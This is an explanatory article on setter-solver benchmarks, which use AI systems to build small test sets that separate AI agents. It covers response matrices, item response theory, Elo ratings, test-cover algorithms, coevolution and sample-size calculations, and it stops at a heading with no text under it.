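# Setter-solver benchmarks: using AI to build small test sets that separate AI agents

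## What a setter-solver benchmark is

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. People have usually written the questions, but in a setter-solver benchmark an AI system, the setter, writes or chooses them. Other AI systems, the solvers, answer the questions, and researchers judge each question by how well it distinguishes between the solvers. A question that every solver gets right, or that every solver gets wrong, is useless for this purpose. The aim is usually a small set that ranks the systems about as well as a much longer test would and costs far less to run.

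An "agent" is the system under test. It can be a language model alone, but often it also includes tools, such as a web browser, and software that governs how the model uses them. An "item" is one question or task together with the method for scoring it. The "solver pool" is the group of agents whose results guide how the test set is built.

The setter's role varies widely. In the most limited arrangement, it only selects items from an existing benchmark, using a record of how past agents did on them. A plain rule can do this. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, keeps only the tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. In the second arrangement, the setter writes new items. An early example is *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), in which GPT-4 served as examiner to other models. In the third, the setters are themselves agents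 in a contest. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and then attempt the problems written by the others.

The literature has no standard names for the setter and solver roles. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) uses "task-setters" and "solvers", while *BenchBench* (2026) uses "designers" and "answerers". For the setter, Xu and colleagues use "author", *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses "proposer", and *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) uses "designer model".

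### Why hand the job to an AI system

Fixed tests become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. They examined 60 text benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's expected sampling error to get a ratio, R, and then calculated a saturation index, e^(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. A gap half the size of the error gives an index of 0.78, and one twice the size of the error gives 0.02. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

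Age and a small number of items were most consistently associated with saturation. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. The result on size should also be treated with caution, because the sampling error in the index shrinks by construction as a benchmark grows. Still, fewer items mean more noise, so a small test has to compensate by choosing its items well.

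Replacing a worn-out test is expensive. Henniger and Poesia note that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, offered $500,000 in prizes for the questions.

Running a finished test also costs money. An agent that has to fix a software bug or book a flight may take dozens of steps, each with its own call to a model. For agents that operate a computer, *cua-speedrun* (2026) adds the overhead of managing virtual machines. Ndzomga reports that the organisers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, spent roughly $40,000, with a single run per configuration and at most two kinds of surrounding software on each benchmark. The median cost of taking one agent through the benchmarks he studied was about $800. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the cost per task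 ranged from $0.08 to $32.00 depending on the model and its software. At such prices few independent groups can afford to repeat runs, and without repeats it is hard to know how much of a ranking is luck.

Saturation and high running costs require different setters. A setter that selects from existing items can make a test cheaper to run, but it cannot make the test harder than the hardest of those items. A saturated test needs a setter that writes new items.

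Some people who build benchmarks are not alarmed by saturation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, discussed the issue with two of its staff in a 2026 podcast episode titled "Are AI benchmarks doomed?". Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, said that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a test that agents max out on the day of its release is useful, because it settles whether they can do that kind of task. He also pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, which by his estimate lasted two years. His colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed that new benchmarks cost more and more to build, but suspected that the value of the answers would keep pace. AI already speeds up the building, by a factor of two in Adamczewski's guess, though he stressed that people are bad at estimating this.

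That is a good reply to someone who wants to know whether agents can do a task. It is less useful to someone choosing between two agents that both score 97%, and Adamczewski himself allowed that things would be much worse if every benchmark were saturated. Akhtar and colleagues similarly accept saturation that reflects mastery of the task, but see a problem when a test can merely no longer distinguish between agents.

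The remarks on AI assistance are mixed. Burnham said the bottleneck was coming up with the idea for a problem, which is a writing setter's job, and the ideas AI systems offered for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems had not impressed him. His requirements were unusual, though, since the problems had to be unsolved, interesting, and checkable by a program. Adamczewski had already noticed newer models making better suggestions for his own coding benchmark. Burnham estimated that it would be possible to simply order a benchmark from an AI system in six months to three years, and leaned towards the later end. Meanwhile, building benchmarks without such help is taking more time and money. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the old recipe is obsolete: text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. There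 is still plenty of room for tests that give up one of these features, but they are slower and more expensive.

Another objection is that when models write, take and mark the test, it may never reveal a weakness they all share, even if setters become very good. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design benchmarks, leaves this as an open question.

### Where the phrase comes from

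The term "setter-solver" comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train an agent, the solver, in simulated worlds where rewards are rare. In one world, the solver stood in a furnished room and had to bring a given colour to the centre of its view. Sometimes that meant carrying a yellow object over to a blue one and looking between them to get green. An untrained solver rarely manages this by accident, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore added a second network, the setter, which proposed goals for the solver to practise on, and a third, the judge, which predicted whether the solver would reach them.

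Three pressures shaped the setter's proposals:

- Validity: a goal is valid if some possible solver could reach it, whatever the present one can do, and the training pushed the setter towards goals that the solver had actually reached at some point.
- Feasibility: this is the probability that the solver, as it now stands, will reach the goal, and the setter had to produce goals at every level of it, from nearly hopeless to nearly certain, with the judge's predictions as the guide.
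- Coverage: this is the variety of the goals (formally, their entropy), and it kept the setter from proposing the same few over and over.

To measure how well a solver had learned, Racanière and colleagues tested it on a fixed distribution of tasks, not on the setter's goals. The distribution was the same whichever setter had trained the solver.

When the aim is measurement, there are several solvers, they no longer learn from the items, and all three pressures change meaning. Items now need to show differences between solvers. A goal that a solver reaches half the time may be excellent practice, but an item that every agent in a pool solves half the time gives no information about which agent is better. Validity becomes soundness, which means that the item has to be fully specified, solvable and correctly scored. An impossible goal wastes a little training time, whereas an impossible item,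 or one with a wrong answer key, counts towards the scores and looks exactly like a very hard one. Coverage now determines what the final ranking measures. The finished set should also rank held-out agents, meaning agents whose results were not used to build it.

### The response matrix

All of this is based on a table of results called the response matrix, which has a row for each agent and a column for each item. In the small invented example below, 1 means that the agent solved the item and 0 means that it failed.

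| Agent | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | q5 | q6 | q7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items q1 and q6 don't separate the agents, because every agent solves q1 and every agent fails q6. Deleting both lowers each agent's score by exactly one point, so the order of the agents and the gaps between them don't change, and the test is two items shorter. Items like q1 are common in practice. In the contest that Xu and colleagues ran, about 39% of the 559 valid problems were solved by every model except the problem author's own, even though authors were encouraged to write difficult ones.

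Every agent in the matrix solves q1 and none solves q6, so neither question separates them. A weaker agent might fail q1, and a stronger one might solve q6. Either result would make that question separate the agents. But q6 might also be broken, and the matrix can't show whether it is.

Items q4 and q7 look equally hard, since one agent in four solves each of them. A, the strongest agent, solves q4 but fails q7, which only B solves. On the other items, B scores 3 points, the same as the average of the three agents that failed q7. So in this pool, success on q7 is unrelated to success on the rest of the test. Perhaps B got lucky, or q7 requires a skill that B has and A lacks.

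Real matrices can also contain fractions and empty cells. When researchers run each agent several times on a task, Ndzomga enters the fraction of successes instead of a 0 or 1. Some cells stay empty in contests such as the one by Xu and colleagues, who do not let a model attempt its own problems.

### Item response theory

A total score counts every item equally, and total scores are hard to compare when agents have attempted different items. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses both problems. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applies it to AI systems, treating them as examinees and the tasks as exam questions.

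The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model. It gives each agent one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b. The chance that the agent solves the item depends only on the difference:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is 1 and the difficulty is 0, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If its ability is 0 and the difficulty is 1, the chance is 27%.

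When every agent attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks the agents exactly as their totals do. What it adds is a common scale for agents and items, and a way to fill the gaps when some cells are empty. It has no means of marking the contrast between q4 and q7, though, because it assumes that all items respond equally sharply to ability. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

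P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If one agent's ability is half a unit above an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, their chances of solving it are 62% and 38% when a = 1, and 82% and 18% when a = 3. A single answer to the steeper item is therefore much better evidence of which agent is which. This advantage holds only for abilities near the item's difficulty. If both agents were three or four units above it, both would almost certainly solve the steep item, and it would be no more useful than q1. An item like q7 would get a discrimination near zero. A negative discrimination means that weaker agents do better on the item than stronger ones, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo regard such items as anomalous.

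A third version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses. This matters for multiple-choice questions but matters little for tasks where random behaviour almost never succeeds. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to language-model results.

Nobody observes θ, b or a directly, so they have to be estimated. One standard procedure starts from a rough guess at the abilities, such as the totals, and finds the item parameters that best fit the matrix. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Columns like q1 and q6 also cause trouble here. The fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty of q1 falls, so no finite value fits best. Xu and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps such estimates finite.

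The resulting numbers are less solid than they look. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so both have to be set by convention. More seriously, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that testing a different set of agents may yield different difficulties and discriminations for the same items. These versions also all summarise an agent in one number, although agents can differ systematically in which items suit them. If q7 does call for a skill peculiar to B, for example, the Rasch model will treat B's success as luck. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) therefore adds a term for how well a particular model and item match.

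### Bradley-Terry and Elo

Contests produce wins and losses between agents, and the usual tool for these is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between the two strengths. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express those strengths on a more readable scale. If E_A and E_B are the ratings of two players, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) / 400))

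With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the chance of winning is 1 / 1.1, or 91%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Henniger and Poesia fit such ratings to duels between language models and count a draw as half a win for each side. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set one arbitrarily chosen model's rating to 1000 and rate the others against it.

The formula has exactly the same form as the Rasch model. As Xu and colleagues observe, the Rasch model is a Bradley-Terry model in which an agent plays against an item, winning if it solves the item and losing if it fails. One unit of Rasch ability equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so a lead of 174 points gives the 73% in the earlier example. Elo-style ratings on two leaderboards may therefore measure different things. *MathDuels* bases its solver ratings on agents' results against problems. *The Token Games* rates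 agents on matches against each other in which each side both sets and solves, so its ratings mix the two skills.

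## Defining separation and finding the smallest set that achieves it

A small test set can tell agents apart, rank them, or reproduce the ranking from a reference benchmark, which is a larger or more expensive test that people already trust. Telling agents apart only requires that no two of them give the same pattern of right and wrong answers. A developer checking whether an update has changed an agent at all only needs to tell the old version from the new one. Someone choosing which agent to buy needs a ranking. For someone who wants a cheap substitute for an established benchmark, even a clear ranking is useless if it differs from the benchmark's.

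Some researchers also want the small set to predict the score on the full benchmark. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues collected the results of 213 language models, used 80% of the models to choose items, and predicted the scores of the rest. In the best case, their average error was 1.2% using 2.5% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions. Predicting scores is harder than reproducing a ranking. In the invented matrix of agents A to D, items q2, q3 and q4 rank the agents exactly as all seven items do, but A's score rises from 71% to 100% and D's falls from 14% to zero.

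### Measures of separation

An item separates two agents if one solves it and the other fails. The simplest measure counts the pairs an item separates, which is k(n − k) when k of n agents solve it. Agents A and B solve q3 while C and D fail it, so q3 separates four of the six pairs. Items q2, q4 and q7 separate three pairs each. *Tight Approximability Results for Test Set Problems in Bioinformatics* (Berman, DasGupta and Kao, 2005) points out that no item can separate more than n²/4 pairs. An item reaches that maximum when exactly half the pool solves it.

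Another common measure is the variance of an item's results, p(1 − p), where p is the share of the pool that solves the item. This is the pair count divided by n², so it ranks items the same way. Both measures are highest when half the pool solves the item, and neither depends on which agents solve it. They give q4 and q7 the same value, although only the strongest agent solves q4 and only the second strongest solves q7.

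Variance can also be high because of luck rather than real differences between agents. Suppose that each agent i has its own chance p_i of solving an item, and that p is the average of these chances. Then p(1 − p) equals the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the luck within each agent's runs, plus the variance of the p_i, which is the real difference between agents. With four agents, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if two always solve the item and two never do, and also if all four solve it half the time. All of the variance is real difference in the first case and luck in the second.

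For a whole test, one can measure the spread of the agents' scores by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between an agent's score and the pool's mean score. The table gives this deviation for several sets of items from the matrix, with each score expressed as a fraction of the items in the set.

| Items | Number correct (A, B, C, D) | Pairs with different answers | Pairs with different totals | Mean absolute deviation | Order |
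|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | A = B, C = D |
| q3, q5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 | A, B = C, D |
| q2, q3, q4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 | A, B, C, D |
| q2, q3, q7 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 | B, A, C, D |
| q2, q4, q5 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 | A, C, B, D |
| all seven | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.18 | A, B, C, D |

Item q3 alone has a mean absolute deviation of 0.5, the highest possible value, but it doesn't separate A from B or C from D. Tests that split the pool into two groups score high on this measure, and adding items that rank the agents within each group lowers the score. A setter rewarded only on this measure could earn a high reward by writing twenty variations of q3.

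Fisher information, a measure from statistics, describes how precisely an item pins down the ability of one agent. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that an agent of ability θ solves the item and a is the item's discrimination. The information is greatest when the item's difficulty equals the agent's ability. There P is one half, and the information is 0.25 for an item with a = 1 and 2.25 for an item with a = 3. Information adds up across items, so three of the steep items are worth 27 of the shallow ones, as long as their difficulty is right. If the agent's ability is 1.5 units away from the difficulty, the steep item's information drops to 0.10 and the shallow item's only to 0.15. Fisher information therefore favours steep items aimed at the abilities that matter to the user, such as those of the top few agents. It also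 depends on the fitted values of a and b, which may change with the pool.

Wang and colleagues use "discrimination" for a different quantity. In their model, an agent either "knows" a multiple-choice item or does not, with a probability that depends on its abilities. Each answer has a plausibility score, and knowing the item adds d, the item's discrimination, to the correct answer's score. If four answers are equally plausible to an agent that does not know the item, it picks the correct one 25% of the time. An agent that knows the item picks the correct answer 71% of the time if d = 2, but only 35% of the time if d = 0.5. When d is low, knowing the item barely raises the chance of a correct answer, whatever the item's pass rate is.

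The last measure is the share of pairs separated beyond chance, meaning pairs whose scores differ by too much to be plausibly due to luck. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is a related measure that uses only the gap between first and fifth place. The sign test is a simple way to check any pair. If two agents were equally good, each item on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements that all favour the same agent would happen by luck one time in 16, and six one time in 32. At the usual 5% threshold, a test therefore needs at least six items on which the two agents disagree. None of the sets in the table separates any pair by this standard. Longer tests tend to score higher on this measure, as do tests with better items. This is reasonable, but it makes tests of different lengths hard to compare.

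### The fewest items that tell all agents apart

If each agent always gives the same result on the same item, finding the smallest set is an exact mathematical problem. Given a response matrix, the task is to choose as few items as possible so that at least one chosen item separates every pair of agents. Computer scientists know this as the test cover problem or the minimum test set problem. Crowston, Gutin and colleagues (2012), in *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem*, list fault analysis, medical diagnosis and biological identification among its uses. A doctor who wants the fewest lab tests that distinguish a list of diseases faces the same problem. (This literature says "items" for the things to tell apart, which here are the agents, and "tests" for what here are the items.)

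The number of agents limits how small the set can be. With m yes-or-no items there are 2^m patterns of answers, and each of the n agents needs its own pattern. So 2^m must be at least n, which means m must be at least log₂(n), rounded up. Four agents need at least two items, 100 agents need at least seven, and 1,000 agents need at least ten.

If the full set of items tells all n agents apart, then some subset of at most n − 1 items does too. All agents start in one group, and a new item is worth adding only if it splits at least one existing group. Each such item adds at least one group, so after at most n − 1 items every agent is in a group of its own. Crowston and colleagues give an example that needs all n − 1, in which each item singles out one agent. For 100 agents, the smallest set therefore has between seven and 99 items, depending on the matrix.

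Finding the exact size of the smallest separating set is hard. Trying every subset works for seven items, which have 128 subsets, but there are about 10³⁵ ways of choosing 20 items from 500. Berman and colleagues credit Garey and Johnson with the proof that the problem is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Crowston and colleagues give an efficient method for deciding whether a pool contains a separating set at least a small fixed number of items smaller than n − 1. Deciding whether it contains one within a small fixed number of items of log₂(n), the minimum allowed by the counting argument, is probably much harder.

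The standard shortcut is a greedy algorithm. *A Tighter Analysis of Setcover Greedy Algorithm for Test Set* (Cui, 2007) describes it. The algorithm starts with no items and repeatedly adds the item that separates the most unseparated pairs, until every pair is separated. In the example matrix, q3 and q5 tie for first choice because each separates four pairs. If the algorithm takes q3, the pairs A–B and C–D remain. Item q5 separates both, so it stops with {q3, q5}. Separating four agents takes at least log₂(4) = 2 items, so no smaller set exists.

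The greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest set, but there is a limit to how much larger its set can be. Test cover is a case of the set cover problem, which is to cover a collection of things with as few sets as possible. Here the things are pairs of agents, and each item covers the pairs it separates. The known guarantee for set cover implies that, for n agents, the greedy set is at most about 2 ln n times as large as the smallest one. Cui improved this to 1.1354 ln n for large pools. He also constructed cases in which the greedy set is slightly more than ln n times as large as the smallest one.

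Berman and colleagues have a variant with a guarantee of 1 + ln n. At each step, their algorithm picks the item that most reduces the number of ways to rearrange the agents within groups that the chosen items don't yet separate, rather than the number of unseparated pairs. Four unseparated agents have 24 arrangements. Choosing q3 splits them into two groups of two, which have 2 × 2 = 4 arrangements. Choosing q2 would leave a group of three, which has six, so this algorithm also picks q3.

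*Approximation algorithms for the minimum test set problem* (De Bontridder, Halldórsson and colleagues, 2002) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm has an essentially better worst case than the greedy one. For 100 agents, 1 + ln n is 5.6, so the guarantee allows a set more than five times as long as necessary. The worst cases are artificial, however. *Complexity, Testability, and Fault Analysis of Digital, Analog, and Hybrid Systems* (Gonzalez, Thomason and Moret, 1984) describes more than 3,000 runs of several algorithms, in which real problems became harder only slowly as they grew. Pools of agents are also usually small. Ten agents can be divided into two groups in only 511 ways, so even a benchmark with thousands of items contains at most 511 that differ in which pairs they separate.

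### Ranking takes more items

The set {q3, q5} separates all four agents only if we compare which items each agent solves. B solves only q3 and C solves only q5, so they have the same number correct.

Ranking n agents by number correct, without ties, takes at least n − 1 items. With m items, an agent can get anywhere from 0 to m right, which makes m + 1 possible totals, so m must be at least n − 1 for n agents to have different totals. This is also the most items that separating n agents can require, but separation often needs fewer. For 100 agents, a ranking without ties needs at least 99 items, while as few as seven can be enough to tell them apart.

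The set {q2, q3, q4} meets this bound. Every agent except D solves q2, A and B solve q3, and only A solves q4. A, B, C and D therefore score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as the full test.

The set {q2, q3, q7} also gives four different totals, but it puts B above A. Of the 35 ways to choose three of the seven items, only three separate all six pairs: {q2, q3, q4}, {q2, q3, q7} and {q2, q4, q5}. Each gives a different order, but all three have the same spread of scores and the same total of p(1 − p) over their items. An algorithm that used only separation and these two measures would have to pick one of the sets at random, and would get the order of the full test one time in three. The builder therefore also needs some evidence of the correct order, such as the total on a longer test.

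The n − 1 bound doesn't apply when items have unequal weights. If q3 is worth two points and q5 one, then A, B, C and D score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two items are enough. But if q5 is worth two points and q3 one, C finishes above B. The weights alone decide the order of B and C in this example, and they have to come from somewhere other than the two items. The bound also doesn't apply to fractional scores from repeated runs, because totals no longer have to be whole numbers.

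Requiring separation beyond chance makes the test much longer. Under the sign test, neighbouring agents in the ranking must differ by at least six points, so a ranking in which every pair passes needs at least 6(n − 1) items. That is 18 items for four agents and 114 for twenty, before any correction for the number of pairs compared. *Improved Approximability Result for Test Set with Small Redundancy* (2007) studies a version of test cover with a similar requirement, that several items separate each pair. The requirement came from bioinformatics, where researchers identify organisms from DNA probes and want some redundancy. The items separating a pair need not favour the same agent, though, so meeting the requirement is not enough for a ranking.

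### Ideal test sets in coevolution

Researchers in evolutionary computing had a similar problem two decades ago. In coevolution, a program breeds candidate solutions along with the tests that judge them. For example, a chess program might improve by playing opponents that are also improving. The tests can come to cover only part of what matters, and the candidates then improve only at that part.

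In a 2003 conference paper, *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, De Jong and Pollack asked how good such home-grown tests could be in principle, and they published a fuller account in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004). They assume that each candidate has several underlying qualities that nobody can observe directly. One candidate is definitely better than another, or Pareto-dominates it, only if it is at least as good in every quality and better in at least one. If each of two candidates is better than the other in some quality, neither dominates.

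They then define a complete evaluation set. For any two candidates a and b, if a does better than b on some possible test, the set must contain a test on which a does better than b. A test on which b beats a does not count. Their theorem is that comparing candidates on a complete set shows exactly the same dominance relations as comparing them on the hidden qualities, provided that one candidate does better than another on some possible test if and only if it is better in some quality. A complete set for n candidates needs at most n² tests, because there are fewer than n² ordered pairs and one test for each is enough. Even an infinite supply of possible tests can therefore be reduced to a finite set without any loss for that group of candidates.

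Suppose that q1 to q7 are all the items that could exist. B beats A only on q7, and C beats B only on q5, so a complete set must include both. It must also include q3 or q4, the only items on which A beats C. The set {q4, q5, q7} is complete. On this set, A dominates C, and A, B and C each dominate D. B dominates neither A nor C, and neither of them dominates B.

On the ranking set {q2, q3, q4}, A dominates B and B dominates C, because the set omits the only items on which B beats A or C beats B. Omitting them is fine for producing a league table, but it removes the only evidence that B can do something A cannot. De Jong and Pollack's criterion keeps every unusual result, which is risky when some items may be unsound. If the answer key for q7 is wrong, for example, the assumption of honest tests fails and the complete set preserves the error.

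Their algorithm treats each possible distinction between two candidates as a separate goal for the tests. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes every distinction that the parent makes and at least one more. A test like q7, which makes a rare distinction, therefore can't be replaced by one that makes only common distinctions, even if it makes more of them. Rewarding the setter for the total number of pairs separated would instead favor the test that makes more distinctions.

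De Jong and Pollack tried the algorithm on number games, in which each candidate is a list of numbers, all of which it has to increase. In one game, a test is compared with a candidate only at the position of the test's highest number. All the tests in a population can easily end up checking the same one or two positions, while the candidates fail to increase the rest. To detect this, the researchers tracked each candidate's lowest number. They report that their method made stable progress on several such games where the standard methods they compared it with did not. But these are toy problems with known qualities, and the theorem covers only the current candidates, so a new agent may differ from them in a way that no item in the set detects.

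### Matrix rank and tests for code

Testing computer programs produces the same kind of matrix. A programming contest checks each submission against a list of test cases. Writing good test cases by hand is expensive, so researchers have language models write them. To judge these test cases, researchers need wrong programs that good test cases should catch. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a matrix whose rows are wrong programs and whose columns are the contest's own test cases. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test case and 0 if it passes.

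Luo and colleagues use the rank of this matrix, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. They interpret it as the number of independent error patterns. The rank is also an upper bound on how many test cases are needed, because a matrix's columns have the same rank as its rows. One can therefore choose that many columns and calculate all the others from them. If two programs agree on the chosen columns, they agree on every column, so leaving out the rest loses no distinctions. For the same reason, any program that fails at least one test case fails at least one of those chosen.

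The bound can be far from the true minimum. Treated in the same way, the matrix of agents A to D has rank 4, although two items are enough to separate the agents. Even q1, which separates no agents, contributes to the rank. Defining a redundant item as a weighted sum of others also misses some redundancy, because two linearly independent items can separate exactly the same pairs, as happens when one is the reverse of the other. Rank is quick to compute, though, and a set built from it always keeps every distinction in the matrix.

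Luo and colleagues keep a small set of wrong programs. A matrix usually has many sets of independent rows of the right size, and they look for one whose programs fail different test cases. They measure the overlap between two programs by dividing the number of test cases that both fail by the number that at least one fails. In their example, three programs have the failure patterns 001, 011 and 010, and the rank is 2. The pair 001 and 011 has an overlap of 0.5. Replacing 011 with 010 reduces the overlap to zero, so the method keeps 001 and 010. Finding the best set is NP-hard here too, so the method swaps programs one at a time until no swap reduces the overlap, then starts again from a new random set.

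They first removed programs that fail more than 80% of the test cases, because almost any test would catch them. They also dropped problems on which every wrong program fails the same test case, since that test case alone would earn a perfect score. From more than two million contest submissions, this left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. They then had 13 language models write test cases by five different methods. Even the best combination caught only about 60% of the wrong programs. Without the filtering, common and trivial mistakes would have dominated the count, and a mediocre set of test cases could have scored almost as well as an excellent one.

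### Whether the item tests anything that matters

All of these methods work from the matrix, which doesn't show whether an item is worth getting right. A question about an obscure spelling rule, for example, might separate agents perfectly.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, try to include this in the mathematics. They treat a benchmark as an incentive. A designer publishes a score in which each item has a weight, and an AI company then spends money on improving its model where the score rewards it most. The designer wants to choose the weights that do society the most good, after subtracting the cost of the effort and of the risk that the company takes on. For a single item, the best weight is

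v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of doing better on the item, x is how much improvement a given expense produces, s is the noise in the result, and r is how strongly the company dislikes risk. If x equals rs, the item's weight is half its social value. If x is four times rs, the weight is 80% of that value. If w is zero, the weight is zero, however well the item separates agents. One kind of training may improve results on several items together, so the formula for many items keeps the same form but replaces x and s with matrices.

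The noise s is variation due to luck, which can look like separation when measured by p(1 − p). Haupt and colleagues estimated it by comparing copies of a small model trained identically except for the random seed. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the noise was about three times as high as on the general-knowledge test MMLU, even after they adjusted for difficulty. They suggest this is because HellaSwag's wrong answers were designed to look plausible to weak models, so tiny changes in a model can flip its choice. A setter that writes very tempting wrong answers might therefore increase the noise along with the apparent separation.

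To estimate w, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted to stay involved. A language model then judged which work activities each benchmark item required. Only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. For each of the 52 mathematics items in this part of the analysis, at least one general-knowledge item matched the workers' preferences better.

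Mathematics items may still be valuable. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, scientists, safety and long-term innovation, and a different choice of values could reverse the result. They also estimated cost and noise with models that are tiny by current standards, with 4 billion and 410 million parameters. The formula is more persuasive than the numbers, but its terms for improvability and risk matter only if companies train towards the test. If someone uses a private test once to choose between finished agents, the value of what each item tests still matters, while those two terms are largely irrelevant.

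Valuing the items differently can change the ranking. In the seven-item example, A beats B by 5 to 4. If q7 turns out to be a sound test of a skill the user badly needs, it might deserve more than one point. A and B would tie if q7 were worth two points, and B would win if it were worth three.

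## Selecting a small set from real, noisy results

The exact bounds on the size of a separating set assume that an agent always gives the same result on the same item, but real agents often don't. A language model's output is usually partly random, and an agent that browses the web may hit a slow page on one run and not on the next. Suppose each result in the matrix of agents A to D independently has a 90% chance of repeating on a second run. The set {q3, q5} uses eight results to tell the four agents apart, and the chance that all eight repeat is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The set {q2, q3, q4}, which ranks the agents, uses twelve results, and the chance that they all repeat is 28%.

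### How many items a noisy comparison needs

Suppose one agent solves 70% of a large supply of similar items and another solves 50%. On a single item, the better agent succeeds and the worse one fails 35% of the time, the reverse happens 15% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. One item would be enough to separate two perfectly consistent agents, but when it ranks these two, the order is wrong 30% of the time.

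Statisticians plan such comparisons by fixing two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good agents and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If each agent answers its own random sample of items, the number of items each one needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 60% and 55%, the square bracket is 0.4875 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so each agent needs about 1,530 items. If better items widen the gap to 70% and 50%, about 90 are enough. The gap enters as a square, so making it four times as wide cuts the number of items by a factor of about 17. For 60% and 58%, the formula gives about 9,500. This fits the warning in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software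 library for such calculations, that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

Giving both agents the same items usually helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. If g is the gap in accuracy and d is the share of items on which the agents get different results, the formula becomes

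n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

If the agents' accuracies are 60% and 55%, about 620 items are enough when they disagree on 20% of items, and about 305 when they disagree on 10%. Pairing reduces the number of items needed because some items are easy for both agents and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out. If the items are all alike and chance alone decides each result, the agents will disagree on 49% of them, and the number needed is 1,530 again.

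The agents being compared disagree on only about 124 of the 620 items, and in the paired formula the rest contribute nothing to the comparison. A setter that knew in advance where the agents would disagree could drop the other items, but in practice it has to guess from the results of other agents.

Repeated runs also reduce the effect of luck, but they don't reduce the error from which items happen to be in the test. For a fixed total number of runs, one run on each of many items therefore gives a more precise comparison than several runs on each of a few. Repeats make sense when good items are scarce.

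Reported margins of error may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Ranking many agents also makes it more likely that some will appear different by chance. Eighteen agents form 153 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, seven or eight pairs on average would still differ significantly at the 5% level. When *evalci* corrects for this in one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant.

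### Rules for choosing the items

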